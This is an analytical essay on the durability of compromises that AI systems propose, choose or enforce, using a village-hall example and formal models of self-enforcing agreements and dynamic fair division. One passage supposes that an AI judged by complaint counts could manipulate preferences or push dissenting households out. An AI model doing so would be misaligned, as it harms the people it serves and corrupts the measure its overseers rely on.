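# How long AI-brokered compromises last: changing populations and preferences, expiry, review and renegotiation

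## What an AI-brokered compromise is and what can change under it

An AI-brokered compromise is an arrangement between people who want different things, on terms that an AI system proposes, chooses or applies. AI systems already do this kind of work. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) lists models that moderate online communities, help groups look for agreement on contested public questions, and inform decisions in organ exchange, food donation and social services. Any such arrangement is based on who the people involved are, what they want and what conditions they face when it is made. People then move away, change their minds or run short of money, but the terms stay the same.

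To illustrate the danger, Freedman imagines that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, had built an AI fitted to the values of the day, and that it had spread as widely as language models have now. People today would find that system's values repressive, and its continued use would hold them to moral views they no longer held. Freedman calls this value lock-in.

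### Compromise, consensus, majority victory and averaging

A compromise is an arrangement that each party ranks below its own first choice but accepts, or has no choice but to accept, because the parties disagree. Philosophers mostly reserve the word for arrangements that people agree to. Wendt, in *What Compromises Are* (2016), defines it as an agreed arrangement that the parties regard as second-best, and adds that they need not have bargained, acted from self-interest, or reached terms that mirror their relative power. The word's original meaning leaves more room for imposed terms, since the Latin *compromissum* was, according to Overeem's *Compromise* (2016), a promise by two disputants to submit to an arbiter's judgment. People who hand a decision to a machine do something similar, because they consent to a procedure and learn the terms afterwards.

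Suppose 100 households share a hall that is available for 100 evenings a year. Sixty households want music in it and 40 want quiet, and each cares only about how many evenings go to its preferred use. An AI system allots 60 evenings to music and 40 to quiet. This is a compromise because each side would have preferred all 100.

A consensus would mean that the households had come to share a view about how best to use the hall. *Justice, Peace and Compromise* (Zanetti, 2011) distinguishes consensus, in which people's convictions change until they agree, from compromise, in which everyone keeps their own judgment and settles for less because a decision cannot wait. Each side's support for the middle option therefore depends on the other side continuing to want something else. A music household gives up 40 evenings because 40 households want them. If those households stopped wanting quiet, it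 would have no reason to give up anything. Support based on a shared conviction doesn't depend on continued disagreement, which is one reason to expect compromises to be more sensitive to change than consensus.

*Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* distinguishes common ground, where politicians can back a measure without conceding anything valuable to their opponents, from the classic compromise, in which all sides gain on balance but also make sacrifices. If all 100 households wanted the roof mended, for example, agreeing to mend it would take no compromise.

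If the majority won outright, the hall would have 100 evenings of music. In *Compromise Democracy Introduction*, Baume and Novak cite the jurist Hans Kelsen's view that a compromise neither fully meets the minority's preferences nor runs completely against them. They also cite the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who holds that majority decisions exclude far more people than compromises do, especially in culturally mixed states.

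An average may be something that nobody would accept. Suppose 60 households love music and name a volume of 100, while the other 40 name 0. The average is 60, and a hall with moderately loud music every night could leave both groups unhappy. A formula meant to find a compromise can also give the majority everything it asked for, depending on how it measures distance. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models an AI mediator that looks for the point with the smallest sum of distances to two groups' positions, weighting each distance by the size of the group. On a simple volume scale, a rule of that form would pick 100, because each step down moves the result away from 60 households and toward only 40. Squaring the distances before weighting and adding them brings the answer back to 60.

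Why 60 and 40, though, rather than 50 and 50? Both divisions are compromises. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, analyse problems of just this form, in which a community divides time or money among uses that each member simply likes or dislikes. Their setting is the frequent, low-stakes decision, where they hold that "fairness requires compromise" and that picking a single winner is unfair on its face. Several rules are open to the community:

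- The utilitarian rule picks whatever the largest number like, and gives 100 evenings to music.
- The egalitarian rule raises the worst-off member as far as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. It gives 50 and 50, because a group of people with identical tastes carries no more weight under it than one person would.
- The Nash rule maximises the product of everyone's welfare. If *x* is the share of music evenings, the product is *x*⁶⁰(1 − *x*)⁴⁰, which is largest at *x* = 0.6.

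Another principle, which Aziz and colleagues call unanimous fair share, guarantees any like-minded group influence in proportion to its size. It entitles the music group to at least 60 of the hall's 100 evenings and the quiet group to at least 40, so only a 60-40 split satisfies it. The AI's division is therefore the proportional compromise, which is one of several possible choices.

Evenings are easy to divide, and Zanetti regards splitting the difference as a problem of distribution. She keeps the term "moral compromise" for conflicts of principle that the parties settle for reasons they see as moral. Her example is German abortion law, which treats abortion in the first three months as illegal but exempt from punishment. Liberals have to accept the time limit and compulsory counselling, and conservatives have to give up a categorical ban. If the quiet households thought amplified music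 sacrilegious, the dispute over the hall would be more like that case, and agreeing on the number 40 would resolve much less of it.

### Mediator, aggregator and enforcer

An AI system can take three roles in a compromise, and the same system may combine them.

A mediator drafts terms that people then adopt or reject. Legal practice has a modest version of this in online dispute resolution, which *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) describes as technology working beside the human mediator as a "fourth party" that may draft joint agreements. The best-known system built for larger groups is the Habermas Machine, which collects participants' opinions on a political topic and writes statements that the group as a whole might endorse. *Habermolt* (2026) compares it with Pol.is, a platform that has people vote on one another's statements and maps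 the clusters of opinion but doesn't write a shared text for the whole group. Such tools can process hundreds or thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, and they have to do so again whenever somebody reopens the terms.

An aggregator chooses the outcome itself by combining people's preferences under a rule. Freedman's proposed system fits a small statistical model to each participant's answers, assembles a "jury" of these models, has each one rank the candidate decisions, and applies a voting rule to the rankings. In the hall, the AI would collect 100 statements of taste and compute 60 and 40. People may misstate their tastes to get more. Aziz and colleagues build on an earlier theorem that no rule can be fully efficient, proof against misreporting, and still guarantee each of *n* members at least a 1/*n* share of the outcomes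 they like. This conflict doesn't arise in the hall because there are only two uses and nobody gains by lying under the proportional rule. It can arise with more uses, and Aziz and colleagues show that the egalitarian rule avoids it if the organisers can exclude members from the uses they claimed to dislike.

Shutting people out is the job of an enforcer, which applies the terms once they exist. In the hall, the enforcer could be an AI that controls the door locks and the amplifiers' power supply.

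Strictly speaking, an AI brokers a compromise when it proposes terms that the parties adopt, and imposes one when it chooses or enforces terms without needing their continued consent. A mediator can only broker. An aggregator may do either, depending on whether the households ratify its result. An enforcer can keep imposing terms that everyone once adopted, even long after support for them has gone.

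### Three kinds of change

*Population change* means that people join or leave, which can shift the mix of views even if nobody changes their mind. For example, ten music households might sell their houses to ten quiet ones. *Preference change* means that the same people start to want something different, as when ten music households have babies and begin to value silence. Either would move the tally from 60–40 to 50–50, and a system that tracked only the tally could not distinguish them. But after the sales, ten households live under terms they never agreed to, while the births leave all the original households in place.

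*Change of circumstances* means that resources, power or information change while the members and their preferences stay the same. For example, the heating bill might double, leaving enough money to open the hall for only 80 evenings, or an engineer might find that cheap panels would allow music and quiet activities in the building at the same time.

The speed of the first two kinds of change matters as much as their direction. Drift (*d*) is the most that a population's distribution of values can move in one period. If at most three households in 100 can switch sides in a year, whether because people move or change their minds, then *d* = 0.03, and a 60–40 split would take at least four years to become 50–50.

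The AI may cause some of the drift. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) points out that an AI system could alter people's preferences or influence who makes up the population, and that less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy. That gives the system an incentive to manipulate. For example, if the village judged the AI by the number of complaints, the AI would score better if the quiet households gave up and left.

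### Default, expiry, review, trigger and renegotiation

Agreements meant to last usually contain some provision for change. The *default* is what applies if the parties fail to reach a new agreement. Suppose the default for the hall is that it stays locked in the evenings until the parties agree.

An *expiry clause*, also called a sunset clause, ends the arrangement on a set date unless the parties renew it. If that date is the end of year five and the households don't renew, the hall goes unused from the first evening of year six. A *review clause* requires the parties to examine the arrangement at set times, but the arrangement stays in force unless they change it. If a review is due at the end of year five, the households must meet and look at the figures, but the split of 60 and 40 evenings continues if they can't agree.

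A *trigger* is a measurable event, rather than a date, that opens a review or changes the terms. An example might be the arrival of the 45th quiet household, which could happen in year two or never. The households have to decide beforehand whether that arrival leads to a meeting or automatically moves five evenings across. In a *renegotiation*, the current parties agree to replace the existing terms with new ones. This needs no clause in the original deal, so the households can meet in any year and adopt 55 and 45, and those who arrived after the original deal have a say.

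The default, meaning what happens if the parties fail to agree, affects the bargaining even if it never takes effect. A quiet household will settle for less if the hall would otherwise be locked than if the household would otherwise get 50 evenings. Where the arrangement has no end date, the existing terms act as the default in any renegotiation, which favours whichever side they already suit.

### Compliance, acceptance and fit

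Calling a compromise durable can mean that people comply with it, that they still accept its terms, or that the terms still fit the circumstances. One of these can easily be true without the others.

Compliance means that music plays on music evenings and only then. Without an enforcer, compliance depends partly on how people weigh the future. A household tempted to play records on a quiet evening weighs that evening against the music evenings it might lose next year if the arrangement collapses. The discount factor, β, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period relative to this one. At β = 0.9, 60 music evenings next year count for as much as 54 this year.

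Acceptance is an attitude in which a party still disagrees with the other side but would rather keep the terms than face what would follow without them. Zanetti separates people who hold to a compromise for the sake of peaceful cooperation from people who are waiting until conditions let them take more. Both comply for now, and she concedes that no one can identify the quality of these motives empirically. Among large numbers of people, acceptance also comes in degrees. Anthropic writes in its constitution for the Claude models that, where full neutrality is out of reach, it aims for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with", a standard well short of acceptance by everyone.

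A compromise fits when its terms suit the present facts. One way to test this is to apply the original rule to today's households, wishes and resources and see whether it produces the same terms. The result depends on the rule. A proportional division goes out of date whenever the tally changes, but an equal split would suit any mix that still included both groups.

The answer also depends on when one looks. Klassen and colleagues propose scoring a sequence of decisions with three components: a measure of how well each person has done so far, a formula that combines those measures across people and moments, and a filter that selects which moments count. Suppose the formula multiplies together everyone's running totals of evenings they liked, and the AI schedules all 60 music evenings first. Checking only at the end of the year reveals no problem. Checking after every ten evenings shows the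 quiet households at zero six times in a row, which makes the whole product zero. Scheduling six music and four quiet evenings in every ten would avoid this. If every evening counted, no calendar could score above zero, because the first evening leaves one side with nothing.

An AI that enforces a compromise can secure compliance even when people no longer accept the terms or the terms no longer suit them. If it locks the village hall and cuts the amplifiers on quiet evenings, the calendar is followed exactly, even if half the village has come to resent it and the tally behind it is ten years old. Anthropic's constitution raises a related worry about illegitimate seizures of power, which have historically needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens and fail when enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing their work. The stakes in a village hall are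 much lower, but something similar happens. When the rules depend on people keeping them, widespread breach is a sign that the terms have lost support. Automatic enforcement removes that sign, so somebody has to ask the villagers whether they still support the terms.

### The kinds of evidence

Direct evidence on how long AI-brokered compromises last is scarce. Some experiments study how deals are made. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), for instance, scores agreements by what they are worth to buyer and seller when they are struck, which doesn't measure whether the parties still comply five years later. Freedman describes keeping a pluralistic AI system current with changing values as a fairly new and under-studied problem, and tests her solution on simulated people from different centuries. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds that methods for aggregating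 many people's values have come to represent a wider range of values but don't explicitly address how those values change.

Most of the argument must therefore rest on indirect evidence. Formal models give exact results for any parties who satisfy their assumptions, with or without an AI, but real households may not satisfy them. Experiments show how people bargain, though usually over an hour or two and for small sums. Laws, treaties and constitutions provide a record spanning decades and centuries, with real stakes. But people enforced nearly all of them, and people can choose not to enforce a rule that is plainly out of date, so this record is a weaker guide to terms that a machine applies exactly as written.

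## When a compromise holds without enforcement

Some compromises last even though nobody can enforce them. Each side may keep to the terms because it expects to lose by breaking them, or because it thinks the terms are right. The two motives can produce the same behaviour for years, until one side becomes much stronger than the other.

### Modus vivendi and overlapping consensus

A *modus vivendi* (Latin for "way of living") is an arrangement that each side keeps only because doing so currently serves its interests. Rawls's typical example in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Prudent negotiators draft it so that both states know neither would gain by violating it. Each state is still ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so when conditions change.

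An *overlapping consensus* exists when groups keep their different outlooks but support the same political principles, each for its own moral reasons. Rawls imagines a society with three such outlooks: a religion whose account of faith leads to toleration, a liberal philosophy like Kant's or Mill's, and a view that treats political values as sufficient without any wider doctrine.

Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi by asking what a group would do if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so toleration between them could last only while neither was able to win. In an overlapping consensus, a group that became dominant would go on tolerating the others. But Rawls claims this only while the groups keep their original views. An overlapping consensus should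 therefore survive changes in population and power, but a change in preferences could still undo it.

Both motives could support the division of the village hall into 60 music evenings and 40 quiet ones. One music household might accept the 40 quiet evenings because the quiet households could otherwise make trouble. Another might believe that every group deserves evenings in proportion to its size. The second household would still prefer 100 evenings of music, so the division is a compromise for it too, but if ten households switched from music to quiet, it would accept a 50–50 division on principle. The first household's response would depend on how much trouble the quiet households could then cause.

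Real agreements usually mix these motives. *Political legitimacy and modus vivendi* (Horton, 2018) argues that people accept a modus vivendi out of self-interest, general prudence and whatever moral principles they happen to share. It excludes only arrangements that rest on serious direct threats, which it considers oppression. *Modus Vivendi Beyond the Social Contract* (Fossen, 2017) cites a definition under which a settlement is a modus vivendi if even one party takes part for non-moral reasons, which would include almost every political settlement. *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* (Ferrara) replies that Rawls meant the overlapping consensus as an ideal to strive for, or a yardstick for judging societies. Rawls's test can still serve as a yardstick in mixed cases, because one can ask how much of a group's support would remain if the group grew stronger.

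Rawls also thought that a modus vivendi could grow into an overlapping consensus over generations. People accept toleration reluctantly at first, because the alternative is endless civil war. Most of them hold their religious and moral views loosely and never work out whether toleration follows from those views, so they can come to value toleration for what it achieves. If they later notice that it conflicts with their doctrine, they may revise the doctrine. Each side also sees the other deliberately keeping the terms, and trust grows the longer this continues. Rawls calls this a conjecture and supports it with assumptions about human psychology and the history of religious toleration.

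### Whether self-interest can survive a shift in power

Self-interest may be a firmer basis for compromise than Rawls allowed. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that a treaty is a poor model for an agreement among citizens. States gain and lose strength for reasons outside the treaty, whereas a democratic constitution itself allocates power and provides for its transfer. Parties that accept the constitution already expect to lose some elections, so an ordinary change of government gives them no new reason to abandon it.

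Basu's argument draws on formal models of *self-enforcing* agreements, in which every party does better by keeping the arrangement than by breaking it, even without an outside enforcer. Citizens in these models have to defend their opponents' rights as well as their own, because people they fail to help will not help them later. She concludes that self-interest alone can motivate much of the moderation that Rawls attributed to moral principle.

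This shows that a self-interested pact can survive changes of government, but not that any particular pact will. A pact is self-enforcing only if the incentives to keep it are already in place, and Basu accepts that unforeseen events can remove them.

### The self-enforcement condition

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two parties share a pie of size 1 in each period. Whichever party holds power could take it all, but they have agreed to split it evenly. A party's utility is the square root of its share, so half the pie gives it √0.5, or about 0.707. If the party in power ever takes everything, the agreement ends, and from then on whoever holds power takes the whole pie.

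Suppose that a fair coin toss decides who holds power in each period. A party that keeps the agreement gets 0.707 in every period. With a discount factor of β, that stream is worth 0.707/(1 − β). A party that breaks the agreement gets 1 now and an average of 0.5 in each later period, since it then has an even chance of everything or nothing. It therefore keeps the agreement if

0.707/(1 − β) ≥ 1 + 0.5β/(1 − β).

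Multiplying both sides by (1 − β) gives 0.707 ≥ 1 − 0.5β, and so

β ≥ 0.293/0.5 = 0.586.

Now suppose that the party in power keeps it from one period to the next with probability 0.9. Let *V* be the value of holding power after the agreement has collapsed, and *W* the value of being out of power. Then

*V* = 1 + β(0.9*V* + 0.1*W*) and *W* = β(0.1*V* + 0.9*W*).

The second equation gives *W* = 0.1β*V*/(1 − 0.9β). Putting this into the first gives

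*V* = (1 − 0.9β)/[(1 − β)(1 − 0.8β)].

The party in power keeps the agreement if 0.707/(1 − β) ≥ *V*. Multiplying out gives 0.707(1 − 0.8β) ≥ 1 − 0.9β, which simplifies to 0.334β ≥ 0.293, so β must be at least 0.876. This threshold is higher because a party that expects to stay in power has little to fear if the winner takes everything. If it were certain to stay in power permanently, no β below 1 would be enough.

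The shape of the utility function also matters. The parties gain from compromise here because they prefer half in every period to a gamble between all and nothing. If utility were equal to the share, an even split would be worth 0.5 per period, the same as the average under winner-takes-all, and the party in power would always break the agreement.

The example suggests that Rawls and Basu are each right about a different kind of change. Take two parties with β = 0.8. Their agreement survives every handover if a coin toss decides who holds power next, as Basu argues, but they will break it if something raises the chance of keeping power from 0.5 to 0.9, as Rawls would expect.

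Slow drift in opinion can make an even split harder to sustain, because the majority knows that the minority will have to wait a long time for its turn in power. Suppose that the party in power has 60 per cent support, needs a majority to stay in power, and faces drift of *d* = 0.03. Its support can fall no lower than 51 per cent over the next three periods, so it is certain to hold power until they end. Even if it expected a coin toss in every period after that, it would keep to an even split only if β were about 0.875 or more.

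The thresholds of 0.586 and 0.876 hold only under the example's assumptions, and more patience does not always help. In Bowen and Zahran's model of a legislature (*On Dynamic Compromise*, 2009), compromise is possible only when discounting is neither too small nor too large. The range of discount factors that allow it widens as the number of legislators increases, which they describe as counterintuitive.

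### Adjusting the terms to keep a party in

When an even split fails, an uneven one may still work. Take the case in which power persists with probability 0.9, and let β = 0.8, which is too low for an even split. Suppose the agreement gives the party in power a larger share, *x*, and the two shares change places whenever power changes hands. The party in power now keeps the agreement if

0.28√*x* + 0.08√(1 − *x*) ≥ 0.28.

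The smallest share that satisfies this is about 0.72. The opposition gets 0.28, which is less than half but better than nothing.

Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996) and Ligon, Thomas and Worrall's *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (2002) derive the general rule for arrangements of this kind. They model people with uncertain incomes who help one another through bad years but can walk away at any time. A farmer with a good harvest is the most tempted to leave, since he would be paying out. The best arrangement that nobody would leave keeps a fixed ratio between the parties' marginal utilities (what each would gain from a little more consumption) for as long as everyone would stay on those terms. If a party would leave, the terms move in its favour just far enough to keep it in, and the new terms continue until somebody else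 would leave. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall tested their model on data from three Indian villages. It explained how households' consumption responded to their income over time, but not how consumption was distributed among households.

Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998), in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, study a political version of the problem in which two parties divide a fixed pie in every period, forever, and the party in power has the final say. The parties' political strength follows a Markov process, so the chances for the next period depend only on the present state. The division of the pie in the most efficient self-enforcing agreements nevertheless depends on recent history as well as the present state. The journal version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), specifies that the ruling party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been even stronger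 at some time since it last came to power.

Limited commitment explains why a past peak should matter. Suppose that a ruling party at the height of its strength would have broken the deal if offered less than 75 per cent of the pie, but has since weakened and would now settle for 60 per cent. The agreement still gives it 75 per cent, because the prospect of keeping that share helped stop it from taking everything at its peak. If it had expected a cut as soon as it weakened, it would have demanded more than 75 per cent at the time. Once the opposition takes office, it becomes the party that could break the deal, so the terms move toward it and the old peak no longer matters. Such a compromise can last indefinitely even though its terms lag behind the balance of power.

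*The dynamics of political compromise* also finds that supermajority requirements, which constitutions use to restrain whoever is in power, can lead to less compromise. A change to the coin-toss example shows one way in which this can happen. Suppose that a party needs a supermajority to take the whole pie, that each party wins one in a quarter of periods, and that the law splits the pie evenly in the remaining half. After a breach, a party's average utility is now

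0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.707 ≈ 0.604,

compared with 0.5 before. The condition for an even split in every period becomes 0.707 ≥ 1 − β + 0.604β, so β must be at least about 0.74. Two parties with β = 0.65 would share evenly under simple majority rule but not under the supermajority rule. The requirement gives them fewer chances to seize the pie, but it also makes the collapse of their agreement easier to bear, so a party that does win a supermajority has less reason to hold back. (For the same reason, a party may want to defend a harsh default.)

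Requiring both sides' consent can also prevent agreement. In *A theory of political gridlock*, Ortner (2017) models two parties that must agree on a policy while their popularity fluctuates and an election approaches. Agreeing at once is always efficient, but when the election is near there may be no policy that both parties will accept. This happens only if a party's preferred policies would lose it votes. The parties could in principle avoid the deadlock by agreeing beforehand to share the winner's rewards. Ortner argues that they can't, because benefits such as influence can't be transferred and the parties may be unable to commit to sharing the rest. A trusted enforcer could make that commitment binding.

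### What an enforcing AI changes

An AI system that controls the pie could also sustain the compromise in the worked example. Two parties with β = 0.4 cannot sustain an even split on their own under the coin toss. If the AI divides the pie evenly and neither party can interfere, the party in power has no opportunity to breach, so its patience no longer matters. In the model, each party then gets a payoff of 0.707 in every period, compared with an average of 0.5 under winner-takes-all.

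The same AI could hold the parties to a split of 95 and 5 just as easily. Without an enforcer, a party in the coin-toss example would take everything as soon as it held power, however patient it was, if a fixed split gave it less than a quarter of the pie. A quarter gives it √0.25 = 0.5 per period, which is what it could expect on average from winner-takes-all. An enforcer removes this minimum, so somebody has to decide how lopsided the terms may be.

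Enforcement also stops the process by which terms adjust. In the limited-commitment models, terms change when a party would otherwise leave. A party that cannot leave has no such leverage, and, as with the locked village hall, its compliance is no longer a sign that it accepts the terms. In his account of acceptance, Horton looks at whether people regard themselves as party to an arrangement and whether they behave in ways from which others can reasonably infer that they accept it. When an enforcer makes breach impossible, only people's own view of the arrangement can show whether they accept it.

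AI enforcement may also make it harder for a modus vivendi to grow into something better. On Rawls's account, trust develops because people see others choosing to comply. If an AI has cut the power to the hall's amplifiers, the quiet households can't learn anything about their neighbours' intentions from a silent evening. Rawls adds that people with conflicting interests will distrust terms that depend on elaborate calculations of welfare, because they can't check the calculations. He was writing about utilitarian arguments in politics, but people could distrust an AI's division for the same reason if few of them understand how it was computed.

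Enforcement destroys more information about some parties' views than about others'. In the worked example, only the party in power can breach, and the opposition has nothing to seize. The shift in terms to 72 and 28 reflects what the stronger party could get away with, which may have little to do with which side has the better complaint. Weak groups often comply with terms they hate because they have no alternative, so their compliance was a poor guide to their views even before AI was involved. Enforcement may therefore protect them while destroying little information about what they think.

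An AI could also penalize a breach without making it impossible. If taking the whole pie in the coin-toss example carried a penalty worth 0.1 in utility, the condition for an even split would become 0.707 ≥ 0.9(1 − β) + 0.5β, and the threshold for β would fall from 0.586 to about 0.48. A party that broke the agreement despite the penalty would show that the terms no longer gave it enough reason to comply. This signal would still vary between parties, because the same penalty deters a rich party less than a poor one.

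### Whether enforcement is neutral between the parties

An enforcer that applies the agreed terms to everyone can still favour one side, depending on what the parties would have received without it. With power persisting at 0.9 and β = 0.8, parties left to themselves could sustain a split of 72 and 28 in favour of whoever is in power. An AI that enforces an even split moves 22 per cent of the pie from the ruling party to the opposition. If the AI enforces 72 and 28 in favour of a named party, that party keeps the larger share even after it loses power. There may still be good reasons for either policy.

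The terms may also be easier to enforce against one side than the other. The hall's AI can cut the amplifiers on a quiet evening, but it can't stop quiet households from spoiling the music evenings by persuading bands not to come. The same rules would then restrict the music households more than the quiet ones.

A larger problem is who controls the enforcer. Basu points out that an agreement which creates a governing apparatus also creates a hierarchy, in which groups closer to power have more say over how the terms are carried out and enforced. An AI enforcer has operators too, and somebody decides when to update it and how it should interpret unclear terms. Fossen criticises theorists of modus vivendi for presenting political authority as the solution to conflicts between groups when it is also a problem. The criticism applies equally to a proposal that has an AI enforce the compromise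 and then treats the parties' conflict as settled.

Suppose the party in power can try to capture the enforcer. If it succeeds, it gets the whole pie for ever, or for as long as an AI can hold terms fixed. If it fails, it gets nothing for ever. With a probability of success *c*, the attempt is worth *c*/(1 − β), while continuing to share evenly is worth 0.707/(1 − β). A self-interested party will therefore make the attempt whenever *c* is above 0.707. β cancels out, so greater patience does not discourage the attempt. In the original example, patient parties kept to the agreement because they would sometimes have lost under winner-takes-all, a risk that a party controlling the enforcer no longer faces.

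Other citizens might still resist. In the models that Basu uses, citizens deter attempts to seize power by agreeing on what counts as a violation and acting together against it, even when the victims are their opponents. But people who have left this to an AI for years may have little practice at it when somebody takes control of the AI.

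## When the population changes

Suppose that over some years, music lovers in the village sell their homes to people who want quiet. Nobody who stayed has changed their mind, but the number of music households falls from 60 to 35 and the number of quiet households rises from 40 to 65. If the calendar still allots 60 evenings to music and 40 to quiet, there are now 60/35 ≈ 1.71 evenings for each music household and 40/65 ≈ 0.62 for each quiet one. Both figures were 1 when the AI drew up the allocation.

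These ratios measure influence rather than enjoyment. Every music household can attend all 60 music evenings, so one that has lived there throughout gets as much as it did before, but its wishes now count for nearly three times as much as a quiet household's.

### Fixed shares and proportional rules

The households could have agreed on a result (60 and 40) or on a rule (evenings in proportion to households). After the turnover, the rule gives 35 evenings to music and 65 to quiet, which brings both ratios back to 1. The rule also spreads out the adjustment. With drift of *d* = 0.03, a yearly recount would shift at most three evenings at a time, so the full change of 25 would take at least nine years. Under the fixed split, the whole gap builds up until somebody reopens the terms.

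But a proportional rule gives each side a reason to fight over who is counted. If the 35 music households brought ten like-minded families into the village, they would make up 45 of 110 households and get about 41 evenings instead of 35. They would also get about 41 if they had 15 quiet households removed from the list, because they would then make up 35 of 85. The fixed split rewards anyone who can influence the original count, but it gives no reason to change the population afterwards because the calendar stays the same.

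A proportional rule also gives a shrinking group little protection. If only five music households remained, they would have five evenings a year. The group can lose the benefit well before that if its activity needs a minimum amount of time. A band that has to rehearse every week needs 52 evenings a year, so 35 may be no more useful to it than five.

One middle course is to guarantee each group 20 evenings and divide the other 60 in proportion. The 35 music households would then get 41 evenings, and a group of five would still get 23. A household that changes hands would move 0.6 of an evening rather than a whole one, which weakens the incentive to recruit. But the guarantee gives groups a reason to split. If the quiet households declared themselves two groups, readers and meditators, they could claim two guarantees.

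### Fairness when the number of people varies

Thomson's *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) surveys the requirements economists have proposed for how a fair rule should respond when people join or leave. Several express what he calls solidarity, the idea that if circumstances change and nobody in particular is responsible, everyone affected should gain or lose together.

When a group grows but its resources stay fixed, solidarity is called *population monotonicity*, and it requires that nobody already there end up better off when newcomers arrive. Suppose the hall's 100 evenings were private bookings, one per household. If ten more households arrived and the AI divided the evenings equally again, each household would have about 0.91 of an evening. All the old residents would lose a little, which meets the requirement.

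In the shared hall, however, if ten quiet households join the original 60 music and 40 quiet households, the proportional rule cuts music to about 54.5 evenings and raises quiet to 45.5. The old quiet households gain from the arrivals while the music households lose. Any change to the calendar helps one side and hurts the other, because an evening taken from one goes to the other. Only a rule that leaves the calendar unchanged when somebody arrives can satisfy solidarity here, and such a rule can't also give every household equal influence. A defender of the proportional rule might argue that solidarity covers only changes for which nobody is responsible, so it wouldn't apply if the music side had recruited its own newcomers.

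Dividing private goods raises its own difficulties when there are several kinds. Thomson reports a theorem by Kim (2004) that, when people's tastes can vary widely, no rule can both satisfy population monotonicity and always choose an efficient division in which nobody prefers someone else's bundle. The proof needs at least eight people. The conflict can arise when people trade from equal shares. If one person leaves, everyone else starts with a larger share, but prices also change, and somebody may lose more from the new prices than they gain from the larger share.

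Some rules avoid the problem by allowing envy. One of them chooses an efficient division in which each person likes their own bundle exactly as much as a certain fraction of everything available, and that fraction is the same for everyone. Thomson notes that this rule is population-monotonic and leaves everyone at least as well off as an equal division would.

Another requirement, *consistency*, applies when people leave and take their shares with them. Applying the rule again to the remaining people and what they hold between them should leave their shares unchanged. Suppose 20 of the original 60 music households move away and, by agreement, take 20 evenings' worth of hall rental with them. That leaves 40 households on each side and 80 evenings. The proportional rule assigns 40 evenings to each side, so every remaining household still has the equivalent of one evening. A rule that always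 splits the hall evenly between the two groups fails this test. It would first give each group 50 evenings, and the 20 leavers would take about 17 of music's 50. Applied again, it would move about eight evenings from quiet to music, even though the leavers took only their own share.

### How many existing shares a newcomer should disturb

An AI can recalculate everyone's share with very little computation whenever somebody arrives, but the people whose shares change may already have made plans based on their old shares. According to *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division*, a newcomer can get an exactly equal share only if everyone else gives up a small piece.

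The same problem arises when computer systems divide memory among users. Google's cluster manager, Borg, can cap the number of tasks that an update interrupts and skip any change that would exceed the cap. *Dynamic Fair Division with Minimal Disruptions* (2015) analysed how fair a division can remain under such a limit. Vardi, Psomas and Friedman give precise figures for identical users sharing one divisible resource in *Dynamic Fair Resource Division* (2022). They measure fairness by comparing the smallest share with an equal share, and they count only reductions in a user's share as disruptions.

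If three households arrive one after another, and each arrival can change only one existing share, an unequal split between the first two allows a fairer division among all three. The first two households get 4/7 and 3/7. When the third arrives, the first gives up 2/7, and the shares become 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The smallest share is never below 6/7 of an equal one. The more obvious method is to halve the largest share each time. This gives two households 1/2 each, but the third arrival leaves shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the smallest is only 3/4 of an equal share.

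If an arrival may disturb up to *k* existing shares, and any number of people may come, the best ratio that the system can guarantee is

1 / [(*k* + 1) ln((*k* + 1)/*k*)].

This comes to about 0.721 for *k* = 1 and 0.914 for *k* = 5. Disturbing five people's shares per arrival keeps everyone within 9 per cent of an equal share, even in a population of millions. Disturbing just one share for every 20,000 arrivals still guarantees each user at least a tenth of an equal share.

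Promising never to reduce anyone's share means giving people much smaller shares when they arrive. Vardi and colleagues describe a scheme for at most *n* users that gives the *t*-th arrival 1/(*tH*) of the resource, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For 100 users, *H* is about 5.19, so each person gets about 19 per cent of an equal share at the time they arrive. The first arrival gets 19 per cent of the whole resource, and the other 81 per cent stays unused until more people arrive. Any such promise requires leaving some of the resource unused, because a newcomer would get nothing if the existing users held all of it.

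These results apply only partly to people. In the three-household plan, only the first household gives up anything when the third arrives, and it loses half its share at once. Equal redivision would have taken 1/6 of the resource from each of the two existing households. Unlike a computing job, the first household might resent being singled out, unless the AI had told it from the start that part of its share was temporary.

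Unequal claims make the task harder. In *Dynamic Weighted Fairness with Minimal Disruptions*, Im, Moseley and colleagues (2020) keep each person's share within a constant factor of a target proportional to their weight. If people only arrive, or only leave, the number of changes needed per person grows as log\* *n*, the number of times one must take the logarithm in succession to bring *n* down to 1. For the population of the Earth, this is about 5. When people both arrive and leave, they prove that some sequences require many more changes.

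Land complicates this further because plots differ and people value them differently. *Redividing the Cake* (2016) treats land reform as such a problem and expects existing holders to contribute to the newcomers' shares. For goods that can't be split, *Fair Division in a Variable Setting* (2024) looks for the least disruptive way to restore fairness after new people arrive or valuations change.

### Why members refuse changes they would like

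In many groups, existing members decide whom to admit, and new members can then vote on later decisions. A majority may therefore reject a change that it would welcome if no further change could follow.

*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 2015), first circulated in 1999, gives a formal model. Members are ordered by seniority, with those who prefer a smaller club joining earlier, and a majority vote sets the club's size for the next period. The member in the middle of the order turns out to be decisive, but who that is depends on the club's size.

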